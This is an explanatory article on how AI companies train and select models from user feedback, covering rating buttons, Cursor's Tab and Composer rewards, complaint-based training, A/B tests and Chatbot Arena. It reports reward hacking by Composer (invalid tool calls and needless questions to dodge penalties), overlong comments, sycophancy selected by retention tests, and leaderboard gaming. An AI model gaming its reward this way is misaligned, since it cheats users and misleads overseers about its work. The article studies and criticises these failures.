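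Keep Activity is the Gemini setting that saves chats and lets Google use them to improve its models. With the setting off, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its models unless the user submits feedback. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, that feedback can include personal content that Gemini obtained from connected apps, such as the user's other Google services.

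Business accounts have similar exceptions. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' conversations by default, but it may use a conversation if the customer's employee rates a response in it with a thumbs up or down. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off the rating buttons. OpenAI lets organisations enable a thumbs-down button in the Playground, where developers try out its models. Users who click it can choose to share the conversation up to that point, including any files.

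These rules add another bias to the data. If someone opts out of training but still uses the buttons, the only conversations of theirs that reach the training set may be the ones they rated, and they are likely to have felt strongly about those.

The terms permit training but don't specify whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating will be used as part of a reward, to filter other data or as a metric in a test. OpenAI has disclosed one of these uses, a reward based on these ratings in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

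## User behaviour as a reward: accepted code, follow-up messages and model switching

Few users press a feedback button, but every user does something after reading an answer. To train on this behaviour, a company needs a rule for interpreting each action.

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation of the open-source reinforcement-learning framework RLinf, describes a short rule for labelling code completions in Continue, a coding assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. A suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if they make some other edit or 10 seconds pass without a Tab. Every suggestion therefore gets a label, whereas a missing heart or thumb rating is ambiguous. But the rule can wrongly record a rejection, for example when the programmer is still reading after 10 seconds, or likes the idea but types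 it out in their own style.

### When to stay silent

The code editor Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, directly on which of its suggestions programmers accept or reject. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025). The programmer's next action is often impossible to predict, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

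Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing one pays only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, and the model does better by staying silent. A company that wants a different threshold, t, can set the rewards at 1 − t and −t, which makes the average p − t. Choosing t means deciding how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. At 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance.

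These rewards ignore how much code a suggestion contains. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance earns 0.25, although the function saves far more typing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code and suggesting more there.

To raise the average reward, J, Cursor uses a method called a policy gradient:

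∇J = average of R × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)

Here R is the reward that a suggestion received, π is the probability the model gave it, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training makes accepted suggestions more probable and rejected ones less probable. Showing nothing earns a reward of 0, which adds nothing to the average, so this basic form of training never rewards silence directly. The model still learns to stay silent because its probabilities must add up to 1, so making bad suggestions less probable leaves more probability for showing nothing.

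An older approach leaves the completion model unchanged and filters its output. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, which found a small statistical model that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

The policy-gradient formula works only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average rate, Cursor receives 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, although many of them lead to no suggestion. Users still respond to enough suggestions that Cursor doesn't need a reward model to predict their responses, whereas Meta needed one because only about one message in a thousand received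 a heart.

When Tab suggests nothing, training also loses information, because nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If Tab stopped making suggestions in some rare programming language, Cursor would get no new feedback on that language, even if the model had since become good enough to help. Policy-gradient methods rely on some randomness in the model's choices, so Tab still makes a few such suggestions.

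### What the acceptance rate hides

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For illustration, if the old acceptance rate had been 25%, then 25 acceptances and 75 rejections would have become about 25 acceptances and 54 rejections. Nearly all of the gain was in avoided interruptions, which is what a reward with a threshold should produce. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates or any measure of uncertainty.

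Acceptance can also be a bad target in the outer loop. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts accepted and retained characters, a measure that gives no credit for code that a programmer accepts and then deletes. A later model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments, until GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

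GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions feature predicts changes to existing code. During training, a large reasoning model grades the suggestions, and developers revise its criteria as they notice new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub then measures what users do in A/B tests before deciding what to release. The table shows three releases from the feature's first year, each compared with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the first two changes, assuming that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

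| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, yet programmers accepted fewer suggestions overall. That may be a good trade-off, since some had complained about too many suggestions, but others wanted more. The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how much an interruption disrupts their work.

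### Other ways to score zero

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over several steps. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) argue that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. They therefore collect billions of tokens from live use and convert users' responses into rewards. After updating the weights, they run automated tests and release the new version if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

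In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. These gains are modest and were published without sample sizes or confidence intervals. Both measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so the gains, like the extra hearts for Meta's chatbot, are weak evidence of better quality.

Cursor designed Tab to receive a reward of zero when it made no suggestion. Composer learned two ways to score zero that Cursor had not planned. The first was to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed commands to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

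Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. For example, if an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, an agent with a 40% chance of having its edit kept earns −0.2 on average by editing. Asking a question, which earns 0, is then the better choice even when the request is clear. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped it from asking them instead of editing, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

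Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. That is fair for failures that annoy people straight away. But a chart of editing rates, rather than user objections, exposed the needless questions, and users typically respond within an hour of an edit. If someone discovers a security hole in the code a month later, the model will have been trained on the reward for writing it long before.

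### Complaints in conversation

A chatbot user's next message often shows whether the answer was any good. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted this feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. They examined 300 conversations from a public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. These contained 101 pieces of feedback, only 9 of them positive. Praise may be rare because, unlike a correction, it can't get the user a better answer.

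Finding such messages automatically proved difficult. A language model flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the manual labels, and it missed 43 that had been labelled by hand. Some of the mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer, which could be a new question or a sign that the first answer had left something out.

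The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on about 8,400 examples that had drawn praise. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's 78% of the time. But a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats beat the base model 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from learning to act as an assistant, not from users' approval.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. A company that rewarded every answer followed by "great, thanks" would therefore reward some answers the chatbot should not have given.

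Complaints are more useful than a thumbs-down because they include details. In a test on 400 planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found that a small model fixed 49% without help and 60% when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. It fixed 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it.

### Training on complaints

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used complaints to improve Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They worked with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about 27% of user messages were renewed attempts at a request with some feedback. For each of these, Llama rewrote the earlier answer to take account of the user's message. Direct preference optimisation then trained Llama to favour the rewrite over the original. (To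 avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had Llama reconstruct the original answers, so some complaints may not have fitted the answers they were paired with.)

A judge model, o3, rated the complaint-trained model's answers better than ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Another version, trained on rewrites made without the old answer or the complaint, reached 46.3%, so including them added about 6 points. On two standard tests of instruction-following, the advantage was only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Ten people compared 50 answers each and preferred the complaint-trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

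These results depended heavily on filtering. A reward model trained on earlier preferences removed rewrites that it scored below the originals, so its scores affected which users' feedback was used for training. Further checks removed low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain on the WildChat test was only about a tenth as large.

Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment used simulated users, which pointed to mistakes people had already found. Real users will sometimes complain about a correct step.

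Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used real complaints to train models. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers to requests where the original answer had drawn a complaint, using either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on these answers. For comparison, they tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The table gives the results for WildChat data, as graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

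| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Positive or negative label only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the hard ones, where Vicuna ended up slightly below its starting score. One likely reason is that complaints often add a wish that the request didn't contain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained to give the improved answer immediately would learn to offer vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta. When the researchers had a model pick out the complaints that would apply to anyone asking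 the same question, only 47.9% qualified. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar problem, because WildBench requests are already specific and training on unstated wishes may teach a model to follow instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues largely blame the judge models, which often missed successful fixes in their tests, partly because they favoured changes of style over corrections. This may explain why a reward model in Liu and colleagues' study favoured answers written without the complaint. It explains the WildBench scores less well, because those requests include no complaint for an answer to resolve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revisions and did not train a model on the feedback. The evidence so far supports training on complaints that a company has filtered for quality and general relevance, but not on all complaints.

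*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from users' follow-up messages without needing a rewritten answer. It recalculates the token probabilities for the model's original answer with the user's follow-up included in the context, then trains the model to move its original probabilities towards the new ones. The paper reports better results on standard tests after training on WildChat, with no loss of other abilities. A user's request for a vegan version of a recipe would still make the model more likely to suggest vegan recipes, though training on other users' replies might counteract this.

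All these methods learn from people who write another message. A user who gives up after a bad answer looks the same in the data as one who got what they needed and left.

### Learning which model to use

In ChatGPT, a router sent each request to either GPT-5's fast model or its slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including measured correctness, how often users preferred a response, and when they switched models.

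This feedback trains the router, the component that picks which model answers. If people who ask about tax keep switching from the fast model to the reasoning model, the router can learn to send tax questions to the reasoning model, but neither model gets any better at tax. The signal is part of the inner loop, but it changes only the router's weights. That limits the harm a misleading signal can do, because the router can't make either model more flattering, though it could learn to choose the more flattering one.

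People switch models because an answer was wrong, because it took too long, or out of curiosity. A user who receives a wrong but plausible answer from the fast model has no reason to switch, so switching data alone would train the router to treat the fast model as good enough. Measured correctness could catch some of these cases, but the system card does not give the weight of each signal, so readers cannot tell how often measured correctness would outweigh switching data.

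### Updates every few hours

Most companies train on stored data and release a new model every few months. At Cursor, users' responses to one version help determine the next within hours. This feedback is about the current model's behaviour, which lowers the risk of over-optimisation. The company can also correct a bad reward the same day. The pace may slow as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often to such agents, but to judge a finished result when they do.

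Short cycles leave less time for a separate check. A seven-day A/B test, like those Meta ran on its character chatbots, would span about 34 five-hour updates, so the version under test would be long out of date by the end. Effects on whether users stay for months would take even longer to appear. Cursor's automated tests fit into the cycle, but they can catch only problems someone thought to test for.

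Small losses can also add up undetected. If each update made the code 0.2% worse, too little to distinguish from noise, and developers compared each version only with the one before, every version could pass while the total loss reached about 6.6% after 34 updates. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline if the tests covered the problem. For problems the tests don't cover, a company could leave a small group of users on the old version for several weeks and compare their work with everyone else's.

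## Live tests and release decisions

Cursor trains its models directly on users' reactions, whereas an ordinary A/B test only helps developers choose between finished versions. Over many releases, these choices can still push a product in a consistent direction, just as a breeder can get longer-haired dogs by choosing which ones have puppies.

### How much one decision can do

A release decision carries very little information. If a share p of candidate updates passes a release gate, each yes-or-no result carries an average of

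−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A decision to release or reject an update provides an average of at most 1 bit of information, reached when half of all updates pass. If nine in ten pass, the average is 0.47 bits. A company that made 100 such decisions in a year would get at most 100 bits from them, about as much as 12 characters of plain text. By contrast, each of Han and colleagues' training runs for Meta's chatbot used more than a million examples.

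Picking the best of several versions can have a larger effect. The formula given earlier for best-of-n sampling, log k − (k − 1)/k, also gives the KL divergence between the best of k versions and a randomly picked one. The divergence is 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for two versions, 1.4 for ten and 3.6 for a hundred. If the scores are noisy, the real shift is smaller.

A shift of 1.4 nats is small by the standards of reinforcement learning, but it can make a single trait much more likely. Suppose one candidate in ten has a habit of flattering users, and the metric always ranks those candidates first. The best of ten then has a 65% chance of having the habit (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for a candidate picked at random. Developers usually build the next candidates from the winner, so the habit is likely to carry over.

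### Why the winner looks better than it is

Live tests are noisy, so choosing the highest score favours versions that were lucky. Suppose a company compares ten versions whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, using a test whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears 2.2 better than the average version. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of that lead is luck and the winner is actually 1.1 better.

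More generally, if s is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the error, then

expected real lead = s² / (s² + e²) × measured lead

The table applies this to some other cases, with s = 1 throughout.

| Versions compared | Standard deviation of the error | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

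When a live test compares ten versions and the highest scorer is chosen, more noise in the results tends to make the winner's measured lead larger and its real lead smaller. Halving the random error usually takes four times as many users.

Rare reactions make this problem worse. A version in Meta's test received about 1,000 hearts, which gives its rate a standard error of at least 3%. If the true rates of ten versions had a standard deviation of 2%, the winner would appear about 5.8% better than the average candidate but would really be about 1.6% better.

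Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the formula above for language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. Their version adds an error that all the rewrites share, because each is compared with the same current instructions. Similarly, in an A/B test, a control group that scored low by chance would make every new version look good.

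The formula describes the top candidate before anyone decides whether to accept it. A gate that accepts only apparent improvements can be even more misleading when most updates are harmful. Suppose an update makes the product worse by 1 unit, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The update will look like an improvement 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the average error in those cases is 1.53 units, so the update appears to be about half a unit better when it is actually 1 unit worse.

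Harmful candidates were common in their experiments. Alibaba's small Qwen models rewrote instructions, producing four versions at a time, for tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions or solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. In a study planned in advance, loops that used 16 questions to select rewrites ended with selection scores 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

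Loops that started from an already competent instruction did worse. With 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but accuracy on the separate questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and stayed level on the second.

Hu and Tang found that a stricter gate could also reject real improvements. On a task of sorting questions by type, requiring statistical significance lost 7.4 points of real gain for one model and 12.3 for another. Choosing a candidate on half the questions and confirming it on the other half did not beat simply keeping whatever scored better. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average exaggeration in reported progress, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

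For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to compare the winning version with the old one again, using people who weren't in the first test. Companies have an advantage because live users constantly supply new reactions, whereas Hu and Tang's loops reused the same questions for up to 20 rounds. Their experiments also changed instructions rather than weights, and scored answers against an answer key. These details affect the size of the exaggeration but not the basic arithmetic.

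### Do A/B tests select for retention?

Some AI safety writers argue that A/B testing will gradually make chatbots better at keeping users, whether or not it makes them more useful. They think the main metrics in these tests are probably retention and engagement, because these are easier to measure than whether people achieved what they wanted, and more closely tied to revenue. Companies would then keep whichever updates bring people back.

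A chatbot could score well on a retention metric by solving people's problems, but also by agreeing with them, ending every answer with another question, hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a rival, or encouraging them to treat it as a friend.

The claim about metrics is plausible but hard to check, because companies seldom publish their release criteria. Meta's character-chatbot team did measure how much people used the product, but GitHub counts the code that programmers accept and keep, which is closer to a measure of usefulness. The argument therefore applies to some products better than others.

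The argument also includes a comparison between A/B testing and reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1. In the simplest policy-gradient method, only answers that receive a reward of 1 change the weights, just as only updates that pass an A/B test change the product. The comparison holds for filtering, since in both cases behaviour that scores well is more likely to remain, even if nobody intended it.

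But the policy-gradient formula also gives a direction for changing the weights, whereas a release gate only keeps or discards a change that some other process has already made. If no candidate encourages people to treat the chatbot as a friend, retention tests can't produce one that does. A failed test doesn't show how to make a better candidate either.

An A/B test provides only a bit or so of information and doesn't show what to change next, but developers can guess why a version won and build on that guess. If a version that asks more follow-up questions brings more people back, someone will probably suggest asking even more of them next time. This makes the outer loop of testing and release more powerful than random mutation, but it also makes the loop depend on whether developers notice and object to what is winning.

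How much retention tests favour bad behaviour also depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose usefulness and flattery contribute equally to retention, but flattery has three times the standard deviation among the candidates, perhaps because making a chatbot friendlier is easier than making it smarter. If the traits vary independently, selection changes the average of each in proportion to its variance, so flattery will rise nine times as much as usefulness. If the candidates differ mainly in usefulness, the same test will mostly select for usefulness.

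People who make the retention argument generally concede that the pressure has been weak so far, since each proposed update yields only one bit, the decision whether to release it. The pressure may grow as companies test more versions more often. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025. The concession is reasonable for behaviour that would have to build up over many tests, but it is less reassuring when training has already produced an excessively flattering candidate, because a single decision is enough to release it, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

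### What single ratings can't see

Live tests can also favour behaviour that ratings of individual answers would discourage. In a hypothetical test of two versions of a meal-planning chatbot, version A gives a full week's plan at once, while version B gives one day's plan and promises the next tomorrow. Users give A a thumbs-up on 20 answers per 1,000 and B on 15, because they would rather have the whole plan. But 50% of A's users return the next day, compared with 55% of B's. A reward model based on the thumbs would train the chatbot to give complete plans, but an A/B test of next-day return would select version B.

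Measuring users' later behaviour can also help. A tutor that makes students work things out for themselves might get poor ratings at first but keep its students for the whole course. A retention test would detect that benefit too, but could not distinguish it from the meal planner's trick.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple experiments to find out when a system starts exploiting such effects. In each, a learner could accept a lower score now to get a higher one later. The learners' own training rewarded only the current step, so the researchers expected them to ignore this option.

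In the first experiment, a learner predicted two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step, so the learner could reduce its future error by increasing its current error.

The second experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner played against its own previous move, with the following rewards.

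| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because it means a supposedly short-sighted learner has begun to give up reward now for better conditions later.

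Learners trained only by ordinary gradient methods almost never sacrificed their current score. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varied the copies' learning rates. Although the reward for each step stayed the same, learners in large populations often sacrificed their current score in both experiments. More frequent selection and larger populations made this more likely.

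The outer loop favoured cooperation even when it selected after every step and used only the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so even a single measurement of its reward reflects the benefits of that earlier cooperation. Similarly, a company that measured only the last day of a week-long A/B test would still be measuring habits that users had formed over the previous six days.

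Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It too had learned the connection between past and present moves.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose recommender predicted which article a user would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the site more. With a population of 20 recommenders and selection every 10 steps, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, selection increased these shifts only when the recommenders predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

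The researchers also tried to fix the problem by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's sacrifices went to the next one. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple experiments but didn't work well in the news simulation. A company could try something similar by switching users between versions every day, which would stop a version from benefiting from the habits it had created. But the company then couldn't see whether the tutor's students did better after a month.

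This is only weak evidence about commercial chatbots. The researchers designed the simulations so that users would change, and their outer loop ran automatically many times on tiny models. A company makes far fewer such choices, and people look at the candidates before releasing them.

### Training on a test or selecting with it

Developers who worry about flattery can add a test for it to the release gate. Suppose half of all candidate updates are sycophantic, and the test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The share of passing updates that are sycophantic is then

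(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

The test has cut the problem from 50% to 18% without changing any weights.

Suppose the developers also use the test score as a training reward. Some updates will then pass without being less sycophantic. For example, a model might correct obvious factual errors like those in the test but still praise users' bad business plans. If the test now flags only 20% of sycophantic updates, and training has changed nothing else, 47% of passing updates will be sycophantic.

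Training on the test may also make fewer updates sycophantic in the first place. If it lowers their share from 50% to 20%, the result is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18%

which is exactly where the developers started. Training on the test is worthwhile in this example only if it reduces the share of sycophantic updates to below 20%. This is the trade-off in the two Alignment Forum posts discussed earlier, but developers can't easily measure either side of it once they have trained on their best test.

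*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the case for holding a test back with a story about Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob announces his sentence in advance on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation. Alice probably finds a French speaker, but Bob could end up paying anyone, whether or not they speak French.

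Companies often do something between what Alice and Bob do. If developers throw away a flagged update and train a new one by a different method, they are like Alice. If they read the failed examples, patch those and try again, they are closer to Bob, even if the test never appears in the reward. Each patch may fix the underlying problem or only hide it from the test, and repeated patching makes it more likely that an update with a hidden problem will pass.

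Holding a test back can't make up for a bad method either. If 95% of candidates were sycophantic, 81% of those that passed the same test would be too. The post agrees, using an example in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test. A model that passes then has only a 2% chance of being aligned. The post adds that several independent tests together could be as good as one very accurate test, though tests written by the same team may well share blind spots.

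A comment on the post objects that attempts are seldom independent, because either many of a developer's ideas will work or hardly any will. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* concludes from this that a run of failures is evidence that the whole approach is poor, so developers should trust the next pass less. Instead of retrying until something passes, they should use the test on disposable training runs to find out which methods are bad. The reply also points out that discarding models is expensive. A company that can afford only one large run may have to accept the result even if it fails, and would then benefit more from anything that improves the first attempt.

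The post *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a pass rate means little without knowing how many bad models the test misses. If a test never flags a good model and 97% of models pass, then about 3% are bad if the test catches 99% of bad models, but 5% are bad if it catches 60%. Developers can estimate the catch rate by deliberately building some sycophantic models and counting how many the test flags.

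The same test may also become less useful over many rounds of selection. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that carried "beliefs", each with a test score and a separate true value. Models that did well on a fixed test left more copies. When a tenth of the beliefs came from a group designed to be harmful but score well, 32% of the final population's beliefs were harmful and scored well. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some beliefs from the other groups could also be harmful and score well. Improving the correlation between test scores and true value helped the most. In the most complex simulation, only a combination of steadily improving evaluators, changing questions and new variation among the models significantly reduced deception while keeping test scores up.

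The simulation uses no real language models, and its results depend on the mix of beliefs that Eicher chose. But it shows that selecting survivors by their test scores for long enough can make the test less trustworthy, even if the scores are never part of the reward.

### Public votes as a target

Companies also use public votes to choose between versions. The comparison site Chatbot Arena ranks models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes. A high ranking brings publicity, so companies have a reason to pick the version that wins the most votes.

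*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

Some of the advantage of testing many versions and keeping the best is luck. On the Arena's scale, a score based on 2,000 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 8 points, ignoring ties. The best of 27 identical versions would therefore score about 16 points too high, which predicts a 52% win rate against an equally good model. If that version then received 18,000 new votes and the site pooled them with the first 2,000, the excess would shrink to under 2 points.

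That supports part of the operators' defence. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. The operators promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after its release. They also said they would state explicitly that every company may test several versions.

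New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences in how well versions please voters. If one of the 27 versions wins because it is chattier, it will keep winning. In a statement that The Decoder reported, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That defence is fair if votes measure what people need from a chatbot, but much weaker if voters reward confidence or charm in a short exchange. Voters often have no practical way to check an answer before voting.

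The programmer Simon Willison objected to another part of the defence, that the site publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He argued that letting companies pick the best of dozens of scores encourages them to game the ranking, and that hiding the other scores deprives others of useful information about how well those companies build models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at once.

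The version of a model on a leaderboard can differ from the one released to the public, as happened with Llama 4. In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place, which puzzled people who had tried it and found it worse than models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* said the version on the site may have been a slightly different one, "optimized for conversationality". The site's operators soon confirmed, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised it to suit human preferences. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site.

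More votes would not have exposed this, because the votes were genuine and the score may well have been accurate for the version people voted on, which was different from the one the public had received.

Leaderboard votes can also move from the outer loop into the inner one. Companies receive prompts and results from the comparisons their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of this data and Google's for 19.2%, against 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because ArenaHard is built from similar prompts, it can't show how much of this large gain would carry over to other uses.

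Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to treat their interpretation with care, though the leaderboard's operators don't deny in their reply that companies tested several versions privately.

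*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from these findings that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is fair, since most votes follow a short exchange, but the claim about persuasiveness goes too far. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired version of the story-question experiment, training against a reward model built on Arena votes made answers much more accurate, so the votes evidently contain some information about correctness.

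The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. This deals with the confusion over Llama 4, but a company can still build many versions to please voters, as long as it releases the one they liked best.

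## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta's character chatbots are a rare documented case in which raters, users and judge models all influence the same product. People create characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web, and one language model plays them all by following each character's description. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper whose figures are all Meta's own, covers 15 versions of that model. Meta kept V1 to V7 mostly internal between March and July 2024, then released V8 to V15 to the public between August 2024 and March 2025.

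The developers' stated goal was to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the characters. They couldn't train on engagement directly, because no formula connects the model's weights to whether someone returns the next day. Instead, they trained on substitute signals and used live tests to check whether engagement had risen.

### Where each signal enters

Paid raters supply the main reward. They read stored conversations or chat with a character themselves, then choose the more engaging of two answers. They also flag unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. Developers train a reward model on the raters' choices and use it to score answers during reinforcement learning. Before training it, they filter out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that it doesn't learn to judge answers by length or emojis alone.

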